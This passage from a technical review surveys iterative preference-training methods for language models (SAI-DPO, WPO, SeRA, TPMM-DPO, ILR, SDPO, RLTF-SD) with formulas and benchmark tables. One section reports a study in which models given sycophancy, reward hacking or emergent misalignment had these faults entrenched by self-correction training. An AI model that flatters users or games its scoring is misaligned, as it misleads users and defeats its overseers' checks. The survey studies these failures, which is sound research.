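If topic i contains |C_i| of the N problems in the pool, and e_i of the errors fall in that topic, its weight is

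$$W_i = \frac{|C_i|}{N}\,(e_i + 1).$$

SAI-DPO then divides the weight by |C_i| to get a weight for each problem in the topic. The topic's size cancels, which leaves a value proportional to e_i + 1, so the weight depends on the number of errors rather than the error rate. A topic with 20 errors in 200 sampled problems therefore outranks one with 15 errors in 20. Rao, Liu and colleagues say they deliberately use the count to protect performance on common topics, but it can hide a severe weakness in a rare one.

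Over eight rounds, SAI-DPO scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than iterative DPO trained on randomly chosen problems, averaged over eight mathematics tests, on all four models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 53.7 with 48,000 pairs, while random selection scored 52.0 with 67,000. Choosing problems from easy to hard, using difficulty estimates from a different model, scored only 49.9. This is good evidence that difficulty depends on the model being trained.

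SAI-DPO is sensitive to the number of topics. With 50 or 250 topics instead of 150, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.1 or 52.3, hardly better than with random selection. SAI-DPO also uses mined pairs, so it has to drop problems the model never solves. A method that corrects errors could keep those problems, which may be the ones where targeted practice would help most.

### Giving less weight to unlikely pairs

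If new answers are too expensive, a developer can give old pairs less weight as the model becomes less likely to write the answers in them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this with weighted preference optimisation.

Their argument starts with an imaginary procedure. The current policy keeps writing pairs of answers, and the developer keeps only those that already appear in the labelled dataset. Over time, each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Instead of waiting for these matches, WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each answer:

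$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't reduce its loss by changing them directly.

The probability of a whole answer would make a poor weight. If two answers have 100 tokens each, with average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first answer is about five billion times as likely as the second. A few pairs would dominate the training. WPO therefore averages over the tokens and adjusts for how certain the model is at each point:

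$$w(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{q_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} q_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here n is the answer's length in tokens, y_t is its token at position t, and q_t(v) is the probability that the current policy gives to token v at that position. The sum covers the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If the policy is evenly split between two tokens, each has a probability of 0.5 and the average is also 0.5, so either choice gets a ratio of 1, as an answer typical of the policy should.

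The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For each prompt, the hybrid data combine five answers from the model with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training data | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, WPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (off-policy) | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Before preference training, Mistral scored 9.5 and Llama 26.0. Weighting helped most for Llama on the off-policy data and least for Llama on the hybrid data. Without the adjustment for certainty, Mistral trained with WPO on UltraFeedback scored 22.0, so much of the gain depends on that adjustment.

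WPO only approximates on-policy training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights don't correctly adjust for off-policy data, but finds that WPO consistently improves on DPO. A standard correction would also account for how likely the original source was to write each answer, which WPO leaves out. Weighting also can't add errors missing from the dataset. In the invented example above, it could reduce the influence of the 400 old failures, but it couldn't supply the 120 new ones.

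Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting pairs by the probability of only one of the two answers. Using only the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen answer's was less effective and in most tests did worse than ordinary DPO. They conclude that being on-policy matters more for the rejected answer than for the chosen one.

That result suggests a way to weight corrected pairs, though Zhou and colleagues did not test such pairs. A stronger model's correction may contain wording that the policy would rarely use. This would lower WPO's full weight for the pair, even if the policy still often makes the error. A weight based only on the rejected answer would keep the pair in use until the error became unlikely.

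The conclusion may not hold for every method. DRIFT kept ChatGPT's bad replies as the rejected answers and sampled new chosen answers from the current model, yet it beat a method that sampled both from the current model.

### Selecting pairs by the model's own margin

SeRA, the method that Ko and colleagues propose, removes pairs instead of reweighting them. It scores each pair by its *implicit reward margin*,

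$$\text{IRM} = \log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l),$$

which is the margin in the DPO loss divided by β. SeRA keeps the pairs with the largest margins. The margins are all zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, so the policy needs some training before SeRA can rank anything. SeRA also has the updated policy generate new pairs, and uses margins to choose among those as well.

Ko and colleagues used Claude 3 to compare models trained on selected pairs with the supervised models they had started from. Across several models, datasets and losses, selecting pairs by margin produced higher win rates than using all the pairs or selecting them by GPT-4's scores. On TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, selecting by margin also weakened the link between an answer's length and its implicit reward, so the model seems to have learned less of the dataset's bias towards long answers.

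SeRA selects pairs with large margins, while DPO's own weighting favours pairs with small ones. Ko and colleagues chose large margins because small ones often come from ambiguous preferences, which makes sense for a dataset with noisy labels. But if a verifier has confirmed both the error and its correction, a small margin may only mean that the model hasn't learned the correction yet. Discarding the pair would then remove an error that the model still needs to train on.

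A pair with a large margin may also be out of date. Training raises the margin on an old error as the model learns to avoid it, so SeRA could keep a pair whose error the model no longer makes. Margins are more useful for finding doubtful labels than current errors.

### Mixing new and old answers

Some developers combine on-policy answers with good answers from elsewhere. For Zhou and colleagues' hybrid data, GPT-4 Turbo scored five answers from the model and one from GPT-4 Turbo itself. A high-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random answer that scored at least one point lower became the rejected one. The data include both mined pairs and mixed-source pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer is usually chosen over one of the model's.

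With WPO, the hybrid data did better than purely on-policy or purely off-policy data on both models. On-policy data alone did better than off-policy data for Llama but slightly worse for Mistral. Zhou and colleagues think the Mistral result was due to the model's poorer answers, which gave it weaker examples to imitate. Corrections might help here, since they can keep Mistral's errors as the rejected answers without relying on its best samples as the chosen ones.

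The hybrid data's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote and scored some of the training answers and also wrote the answers the models had to beat in the test. On MT-Bench, a separate set of 80 questions, the hybrid data made little difference to the average scores. With DPO, Mistral scored 7.14 out of 10 after hybrid training and 7.36 after off-policy training, while Llama scored 8.16 and 8.10.

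A developer can also mix sources within a single answer. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained speech models on pairs in which the chosen answer was expert speech and the rejected one was the model's own output. In one version, the chosen answers in the first stage began with expert speech and continued with the model's own. For the second stage, Vu and colleagues used complete expert recordings as the chosen answers and generated new rejected ones. This two-stage training sometimes recovered quality that direct training on expert speech had lost, but it did not reliably improve on the original model.

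Mixing only partly replaces refreshing. The model's answers still go out of date, and the outside answers may teach the model a different style. But a developer can keep the expensive expert answers for longer and regenerate only the cheaper rejected ones.

### Measuring the mismatch

A developer can measure mismatch most directly by rerunning the stored prompts on the current model and counting how many of the old failures recur. In the invented example, the model repeats 120 of its 400 original failures in round 2, a recurrence rate of 30%.

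This rate needs a baseline, because some recorded failures happened by chance and the starting model might not repeat them. Running that model twice on the same prompts gives the baseline. If it repeated only 300 of its 400 failures on the second attempt, training would have reduced recurrence from 75% to 30%, not from 100%. The developer should also check whether the trained model makes the same mistake again, since a new mistake on an old prompt needs a new correction.

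Recurrence can't reveal errors on prompts outside the stored data. For that, the developer needs a fresh sample, ideally of the prompts that users will actually send. If p_j is the share of stored failures that belong to type j, and q_j is the share of current failures that do, the difference between the two distributions is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j-q_j|.$$

A d of 0 means the mix of errors is the same, and 1 means it has completely changed. Between rounds 1 and 3 of the example, d is 0.62. Because d measures only the mix, it would be 0 if every error became half as common.

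Likelihood provides a cheaper check because the model only has to score stored text. Guo and colleagues used it to show initial mismatch: GPT-2 Large gave much lower probabilities to summaries from PaLM 2-S than to its own. To look for gradual mismatch, a developer can compare stored rejected answers with new answers from the current model. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token under that model. Vu and colleagues use a support score, which here would be

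$$s = \min\{1,\; e^{\ell_{\text{stored}}-\ell_{\text{new}}}\}.$$

If the stored answers have an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the new ones −0.5, the score is about 0.50. For corrected pairs, new failures make a better comparison than new answers in general, because even current errors may be less likely than good answers. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is on-policy, since bland or repetitive text can also be very likely.

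A fall in the likelihood of a model's old answers means they are becoming less typical of the model, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is improving. In one experiment, Vu and colleagues tracked fixed samples of a speech model's original output. With β at 0.01, both APO-zero and WPO made these samples much less likely, lowering their average log-probability per token by 9.2 and 8.4 respectively. But the word error rate, which started at 3.87%, fell slightly to 3.77% with APO-zero and rose to 25.57% with WPO.

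A team could run these checks on a few hundred prompts after each round. With 200 stored failures and a recurrence rate of 30%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, small enough to detect a large change. No study described here establishes a threshold for when to refresh the data. A team could set one by briefly training two copies of the model, one on the stored pairs and one on new pairs, and checking which makes fewer errors on prompts neither has seen.

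## What happens when the loop is repeated

Generating new pairs each round creates a feedback loop, because each model generates the data used to train the next. A bias too small to notice in one round can grow over many rounds.

### Settling, cycling and concentrating

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this feedback mathematically. They consider a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. For any two answers i and j, P_ij is the probability that a judge prefers i, and the analysis assumes that these probabilities are known. In each round, the developer samples answers, compares them and trains the policy to the exact optimum of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. The new policy is then

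$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big), \qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

The sum is answer i's average chance of beating the sampled answers, so an answer becomes more likely if it tends to beat what the model currently writes. The developer controls three settings:

- α sets how closely the reference model follows the policy. At 0 it stays fixed, and at 1 the current policy replaces it every round.
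- λ is the on-policy share of the sampled answers. The rest come from a fixed source, π₀.
- γ sets the strength of each update. It works like the inverse of DPO's β, so a larger γ lets the policy move further.

Suppose there are three answers, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. Such a cycle can arise when judges apply different criteria to different comparisons. The table shows the probability of each answer, in per cent, calculated from the formula with fully on-policy sampling, γ = 5 and an original reference model that makes the three answers equally likely.

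| Round | Reference replaced every round (α = 1) | Reference fixed (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 4 | 10, 15, 75 | 42, 32, 27 |
| 7 | 3, 87, 10 | 32, 39, 30 |
| 10 | 61, 38, under 1 | 30, 34, 36 |

While A is common, C wins most of its comparisons and takes over. Then B overtakes C, and A overtakes B. With a fixed reference the swings die away, but with a constantly replaced one they grow. If each answer wins with probability ½ + c, Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable when

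$$\alpha^2+\frac{c^2\gamma^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

With α at 1, any amount of on-policy sampling is enough to cause cycling. They also prove that, whatever the judge's preferences, the process settles on a single policy if

$$\alpha+\frac{\gamma\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert_2<1,$$

where the double bars measure the most that the matrix of preferences, with ½ subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. This condition is cautious. In the fixed-reference example the left side is 1.3, yet the policy still settles.

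A consistent ranking can cause a different problem, in which repeated training turns a slight preference into near-certainty. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C 55% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities with γ at 5, A's probability levels off at 42% if the reference is fixed. If the policy replaces the reference every round, A's probability reaches 92% after ten rounds and over 99% after twenty. With α at 0.9, it levels off at 92%. More on-policy sampling can concentrate the policy further, though it makes no difference in this simple case.

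Concentration on A is welcome if A is the only right answer, but not if B and C are reasonable alternatives. Cycling should be less of a concern with answer keys and unit tests, because a check that only marks answers right or wrong can't rank them in a circle.

To test whether their results hold for realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used human ratings of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. They built 118 sets of four answers with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, then ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each. On average, higher values of α and of γλ produced larger swings in the cyclic sets and more concentration in the consistent ones. These were simulations, and the researchers did not train a language model. The cycles also arose partly because they judged each pair of answers by a randomly chosen quality, so the number of cycles doesn't show how often real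 preferences are circular.

The analysis recommends weaker updates, some off-policy data and a reference model that stays close to the original. But a fixed reference also has risks, and it made answers worse in Lanchantin and colleagues' online training run on mathematics.

### Mistakes inherited through the reference model

Replacing the reference model also carries wrong labels forward. DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the multiplications accumulate, and after T rounds

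$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big),$$

where π₀ is now the starting model and r_t is the reward implied by the labels in round t. Random labelling errors partly cancel in this sum, but an error that recurs every round keeps growing. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards its state before the first mistake.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, try to limit this by using a weighted average of the parameters of the starting model and every later policy so far as the reference. Their method learns the averaging weights from preference pairs while the old models stay frozen, and adds a term that discourages relying on just one of them. The averaged model serves only as the next reference, and the final model is the policy from the last round.

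Fu and Xue tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with dialogues about helpfulness. After each round, the policy wrote new answers and a reward model ranked them to form mined pairs. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. The table shows how often a judging model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the supervised model it started from.

| Share of labels reversed | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
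|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With 10% of labels reversed, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then declined. A plain average of the old models reached 63.7% in the third round, so much of TPMM-DPO's advantage comes from its learned weights.

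But TPMM-DPO was also 6.9 points ahead when no labels were reversed, so resistance to noise can't be the whole explanation. TPMM-DPO also helps little once half the labels are wrong. Fu and Xue tested only random reversals, on one small model, over three rounds. A real judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, and because TPMM-DPO learns its weights from preference labels, a consistent mistake could lead it to give more weight to the models that had learned that mistake.

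### When the two answers become too alike

Even with perfect labels, mined pairs can become less useful as the model improves. In a *self-rewarding* loop, the model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the best and worst. As training makes its answers better and more uniform, the worst one is no longer very bad.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank about ninefold. If the reward difference fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, then under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that a judge picks the better answer would fall from 71% to 52%, and the labels would be nearly random.

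The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. Let h_w and h_l be those representations. Wang and colleagues show that the part of DPO's gradient that sets its direction obeys

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rVert\;\le\;C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert,$$

where C is a constant that depends on the pair. If C stays bounded while the representations converge, the two gradients cancel and training stalls. That doesn't make every small edit useless, because the gradient from one decisive word can remain.

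Their remedy draws on older and newer versions of the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The starting model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs. This temporary "future" model writes seven more answers, and the best of them replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher.
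4. The current model trains on the updated pairs.

Each round of this method trains the model twice, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.9% for self-rewarding. Four rounds with the starting model's bad answers but without the future model reached 25.7%, so the old rejected answers accounted for most of the gain. The full method's gain over self-rewarding was larger on Qwen2.5-7B (34.0% compared with 21.5%), smaller on Llama-3.1-70B (38.7% compared with 35.6%) and negligible on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

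Like DRIFT's results, these complicate the case for keeping rejected answers on-policy. Old rejected answers may help because they remain clearly worse overall than the preferred ones, even if they do little to correct the model's newest mistakes.

Corrected pairs could avoid the trade-off. A loop that collects only confirmed failures doesn't have to reject a good answer just because it scored lowest. As the model improves, the loop should produce fewer pairs, but each would still contrast a wrong answer with a right one. None of these experiments tested this idea, which depends on a verifier that can recognise the remaining errors.

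### Errors shared by the model and its judge

If the model and its judge have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark the model's error as correct. In the Brendan Canty example, suppose both had learned that he was a poet. "Poet" would never enter the data as a failure. If the model gave the right answer, "musician", the judge would flag it as an error, the model would change it to "poet", and a second check by the same judge would approve the change.

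Repeating the loop increases the share of remaining errors that the judge cannot recognise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the judge can recognise 80 of them. If each round removes half of the recognisable errors and none of the others, 5 recognisable errors are left after four rounds. The judge would find 94% fewer errors than at the start, but 25 would remain, including the 20 it cannot recognise.

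Adding more judging models may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A better remedy is to use information that the model lacks, such as an answer key, a program's test results or the judgment of a person with the relevant knowledge. The developer should also use this information to check a random sample of accepted answers, since the errors that the models share are among them.

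Using a separate judge doesn't always improve results. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with a 6-billion-parameter judging model, performance was about the same overall, but a 13-billion-parameter judge improved both self-rewarding and their own method. They didn't measure whether the larger judge caught the trained model's false beliefs.

### Strengthening faults the model already has

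Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model with a known fault trains on its own output. They gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults:

- sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem;
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in general;
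- spurious correlation, or relying on a misleading cue when judging restaurant reviews.

The study covers 108 of these deliberately flawed models and 602 training runs. In most runs, the flawed model answered new prompts, a procedure selected or revised its answers, and the model then went through one round of supervised training on the results. In one procedure, self-refinement, the model writes a draft and then improves it, much like the correction step in the full loop. Two other procedures train the model to respond similarly whether or not a prompt contains a biasing cue. No run used preference pairs, so the study provides evidence about what goes into the chosen answers rather than about DPO itself.

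When a sycophantic model was asked to improve its own answers (self-refinement), its sycophancy rose by 7.8 percentage points on average and fell in only 25% of runs. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, while spurious correlation was as likely to rise as to fall.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is uniform. Agreeing with the user works for almost any prompt, whereas reward hacking took different forms from one answer to the next. This difference may depend on model size. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points, perhaps because larger models exploit scoring flaws more consistently.

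Entrenchment was weak or absent under some conditions. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, so earlier training against the fault may offer some protection. Training on the model's single most likely answer, with no selection or revision, lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, although it fell in only 30% of runs. Earlier work that reduced sycophancy through consistency training started from models whose answers to unbiased prompts were mostly sound.

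Using a separate reward model to choose among the flawed model's answers did not solve the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. The exact role of selection is still unclear, because in most of the cases examined, an answer's score hardly predicted whether it contained the fault.

The faults were artificial, and the sycophantic models learned theirs from only about 20 examples. Still, the study is a good reason to be careful about letting a model correct itself without outside information. A pair in which both answers are sycophantic can't teach the model to stop being sycophantic. Giving the corrector the right answer should help, since the correction then has to disagree with the user when the user is wrong. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with such faults before this kind of training and testing for them again afterwards.

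### Correcting the training data instead

Some of a model's errors come from the demonstrations used in its supervised training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ask whether unreliable comparisons are better used for preference training or for correcting those demonstrations.

In their main experiments, a small model supplied both the flawed demonstrations and the flawed comparisons for a larger one. The preference method was iterative DPO on mined pairs. The alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), works as follows:

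1. The developer splits the demonstrations in half and trains one model on each half.
2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat a memorised mistake.
3. The unreliable judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Preferred new answers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round, with the judge's most confident choices first.
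5. A fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the revised dataset.

The replacement is written independently of the old answer. Restarting from the pretrained model also breaks part of the feedback loop, because earlier mistakes can persist in the data but aren't carried over in the parameters.

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

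| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to a tradeoff in choosing β. A small β lets the policy learn the judge's mistakes, while a large β keeps it too close to a starting model that has already learned the mistakes in the demonstrations. When they used perfect comparisons instead, DPO improved the model, and smaller values of β worked best.

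The rDPO result is also relevant to TPMM-DPO. In Fu and Xue's experiments, rDPO did well, with a win rate of 65.9%, but the label errors were random. Here a small model made systematic errors, and rDPO did no better than ordinary DPO. A method's success with randomly reversed labels is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a real judge's mistakes.

ILR still needs the comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the judge, performance got worse on every task. They also tested ILR with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, misunderstood the term and described an unmapped forest. Another participant later chose the model's correct explanation to replace that demonstration. Over two rounds, ILR improved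 a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did.

These results suggest that a developer should find out where an error came from before deciding how to use its correction. If the model learned the error from a bad demonstration, replacing the demonstration and retraining may work better than training against the error afterwards. Even with perfect comparisons, one round of ILR improved a model trained on flawed demonstrations more than one round of DPO did.

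Supervised training may not be the best use of every correction. In PACE, preference training did much better than supervised training on the corrections alone. Preference pairs seem better suited to errors that a reliable check can confirm and that remain after the developer has cleaned up the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar order, with DPO after several rounds of ILR, but they did not test it.

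## Learning from corrections without preference pairs

A model can also learn from a failed attempt and its correction without treating them as a preference pair. In *self-distillation*, a model makes predictions with extra information it won't have when it is used, such as an error message, and then learns to match those predictions without it. Another approach keeps the failed attempt in the prompt and trains the model to repair it, so that the model can correct itself while answering.

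### Rescoring the original answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) that can learn from a failed answer without a corrected one. One model plays two roles. The *student* sees only the question, while the *self-teacher* also sees feedback on the student's answer. Each training step works as follows:

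1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. A program or a judge returns feedback on each answer, such as a runtime error or a failed test.
3. The self-teacher's prompt adds a correct solution if one of the student's other attempts succeeded, or the feedback if none did.
4. The self-teacher calculates how likely each token of the original answer now is. It doesn't write a new answer.
5. Training moves the student's predictions towards the self-teacher's at every position.

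Let f be the added information and y_{<t} the part of the answer before token t. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big),$$

where sg means that training treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed. Without it, the self-teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. For any possible next token v, the training signal is

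$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1 after `range(1, n`, and the feedback changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The signal is then −1.5 for the plus sign and +2.1 for the bracket. It is close to zero for tokens that the feedback doesn't affect, such as the function's name. The model learns to write the bracket even though no answer in the data has one there.

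A corrected pair would work in much the same way here, because DPO ignores the text that two answers share before their first difference. The methods differ more on a long answer with several mistakes. DPO gives every token after the first difference the same weight, whereas SDPO can penalise only the faulty tokens.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same score, reached 41.2%. The model apparently trained on the same problems, with half of each problem's tests hidden, so these figures don't show how well it would do on new problems.

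They also had the initial self-teacher write new answers and used supervised learning to train the student on those that passed. This reached 42.7%, using twice as many generations per step as SDPO. Rescoring the model's own attempts therefore worked better than imitating corrected ones, although the corrections came from the starting model, while SDPO's signal changed as the model improved.

On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Most of that lead came from one result: Olmo3-7B scored 80.0% on chemistry with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

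SDPO depends on the model's ability to make sense of feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also needs a stable self-teacher. When the self-teacher changed as quickly as the student, training eventually diverged, so Hübotter and colleagues used a slowly changing copy.

SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with fewer fillers such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, but it may have a drawback. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) cites a study in which a well-informed self-teacher made the model express less uncertainty, which improved its results on familiar tasks and worsened them on unfamiliar ones.

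### Learning to give the second answer first

The model can also write a second answer after reading the feedback, and then learn to give that answer straight away. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call this method RLTF-SD. The model gives a first answer y₀ to the prompt x₀, receives a critique, and writes a revision y₁. Training then changes the probability of the revision given only the original prompt, in the direction

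$$\big(R(y_1)-\bar R_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0),$$

where R(y₁) is the revision's reward and R̄₀ is the average reward of the first answers to that prompt. If a quarter of the first answers are right, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

Reinforcement learning would normally compare each revision with the other revisions. Song and colleagues instead compare revisions with first answers, because good feedback can make nearly all the revisions correct. If eight revisions each have a 95% chance of being right, all eight will be right about two-thirds of the time, and comparing them with each other would then give every revision a weight of zero. Comparing them with first answers provides a training signal until the model no longer needs the feedback.

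The revisions are somewhat off-policy, because the model wrote them with a critique in its prompt. The exact adjustment would multiply each weight by π(y₁|x₀)/π(y₁|x₁), where x₁ is the prompt with the critique. This ratio varies enormously for long answers. If each token is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio for a 500-token revision is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues left the ratio out, which biased training slightly but made it more stable and effective.

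The failure and its revision are the two texts that a corrected pair would contain. DPO contrasts them directly, while this loss uses the first answers only to set the baseline that a revision has to beat. The model also learns from revisions that are still wrong. Supervised training on only the correct revisions performed worse.

RLTF-SD beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the two-turn conversations improved the second answers but hardly changed the first, so learning to use feedback doesn't by itself remove the need for it.

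A revision can take an entirely different approach from the failed attempt. SDPO can't switch approaches as easily, because it evaluates each token after what the student has already written. If a solution starts from a bad idea, better predictions near its end may not help much. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes some later methods that combine revision with SDPO's scoring by giving the self-teacher a revision and then having it rescore the original attempt.

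### Feedback that follows the model's own steps

The self-teacher's predictions depend on what its prompt contains. Hübotter and colleagues compared results for four versions of the prompt on the programming problems after 60 training steps.

| Information given to the self-teacher | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
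| The model's own correct solution, if any | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt made the results worse, whereas in PACE it helped the model write a correction. A language model tends to repeat text that is already in its prompt. With the failed attempt in the prompt, the self-teacher's own answers produced the same test output as that attempt 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% without it.

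Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, make use of this copying. A larger model, QwQ-32B, takes the student's mathematical solution and a reference solution as input. It copies the student's correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step, and continues from there while staying close to the student's approach. The self-teacher receives this step-by-step critique, so it gives high probability to the steps the student got right and low probability to the mistake.

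Kara and Ersoy compared showing the self-teacher a step-by-step critique with showing it the reference solution, and with GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 problems and sampled 12 answers to each of 30 test problems. With the step-by-step critique, 35.83% of the answers were correct, 5.27 points more than with the reference solution and 16.11 points more than with GRPO.

A correct reference solution can be a poor guide for judging a student's working. When the student had solved a problem correctly by another method, the self-teacher with the reference solution still lowered the probability of nearly every token, because the wording and notation differed. Yamamoto and Kawahara found a similar problem in mixed-source pairs, where DPO taught the writer's style along with the facts. A critique with the words "this step is correct" but no copy of the step also lowered the probability of sound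 reasoning.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The difference of 5.27 points is 19 of 360 answers, and Kara and Ersoy used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint for each method and measure. They also selected training and test problems that the critic could solve but the student solved less than a third of the time, which favours learning from feedback over GRPO. The critique came from a much larger model, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3-1.7B could have written useful critiques for itself.

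### When raw feedback is too weak

An error message often shows that something failed without showing why. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SDPO works with such messages alone. On FiNER, which involves labelling financial terms in company filings, the researchers reduced the number of answers per question from eight to one. The self-teacher then had no successful attempt from the same group to use, and SDPO's accuracy fell substantially.

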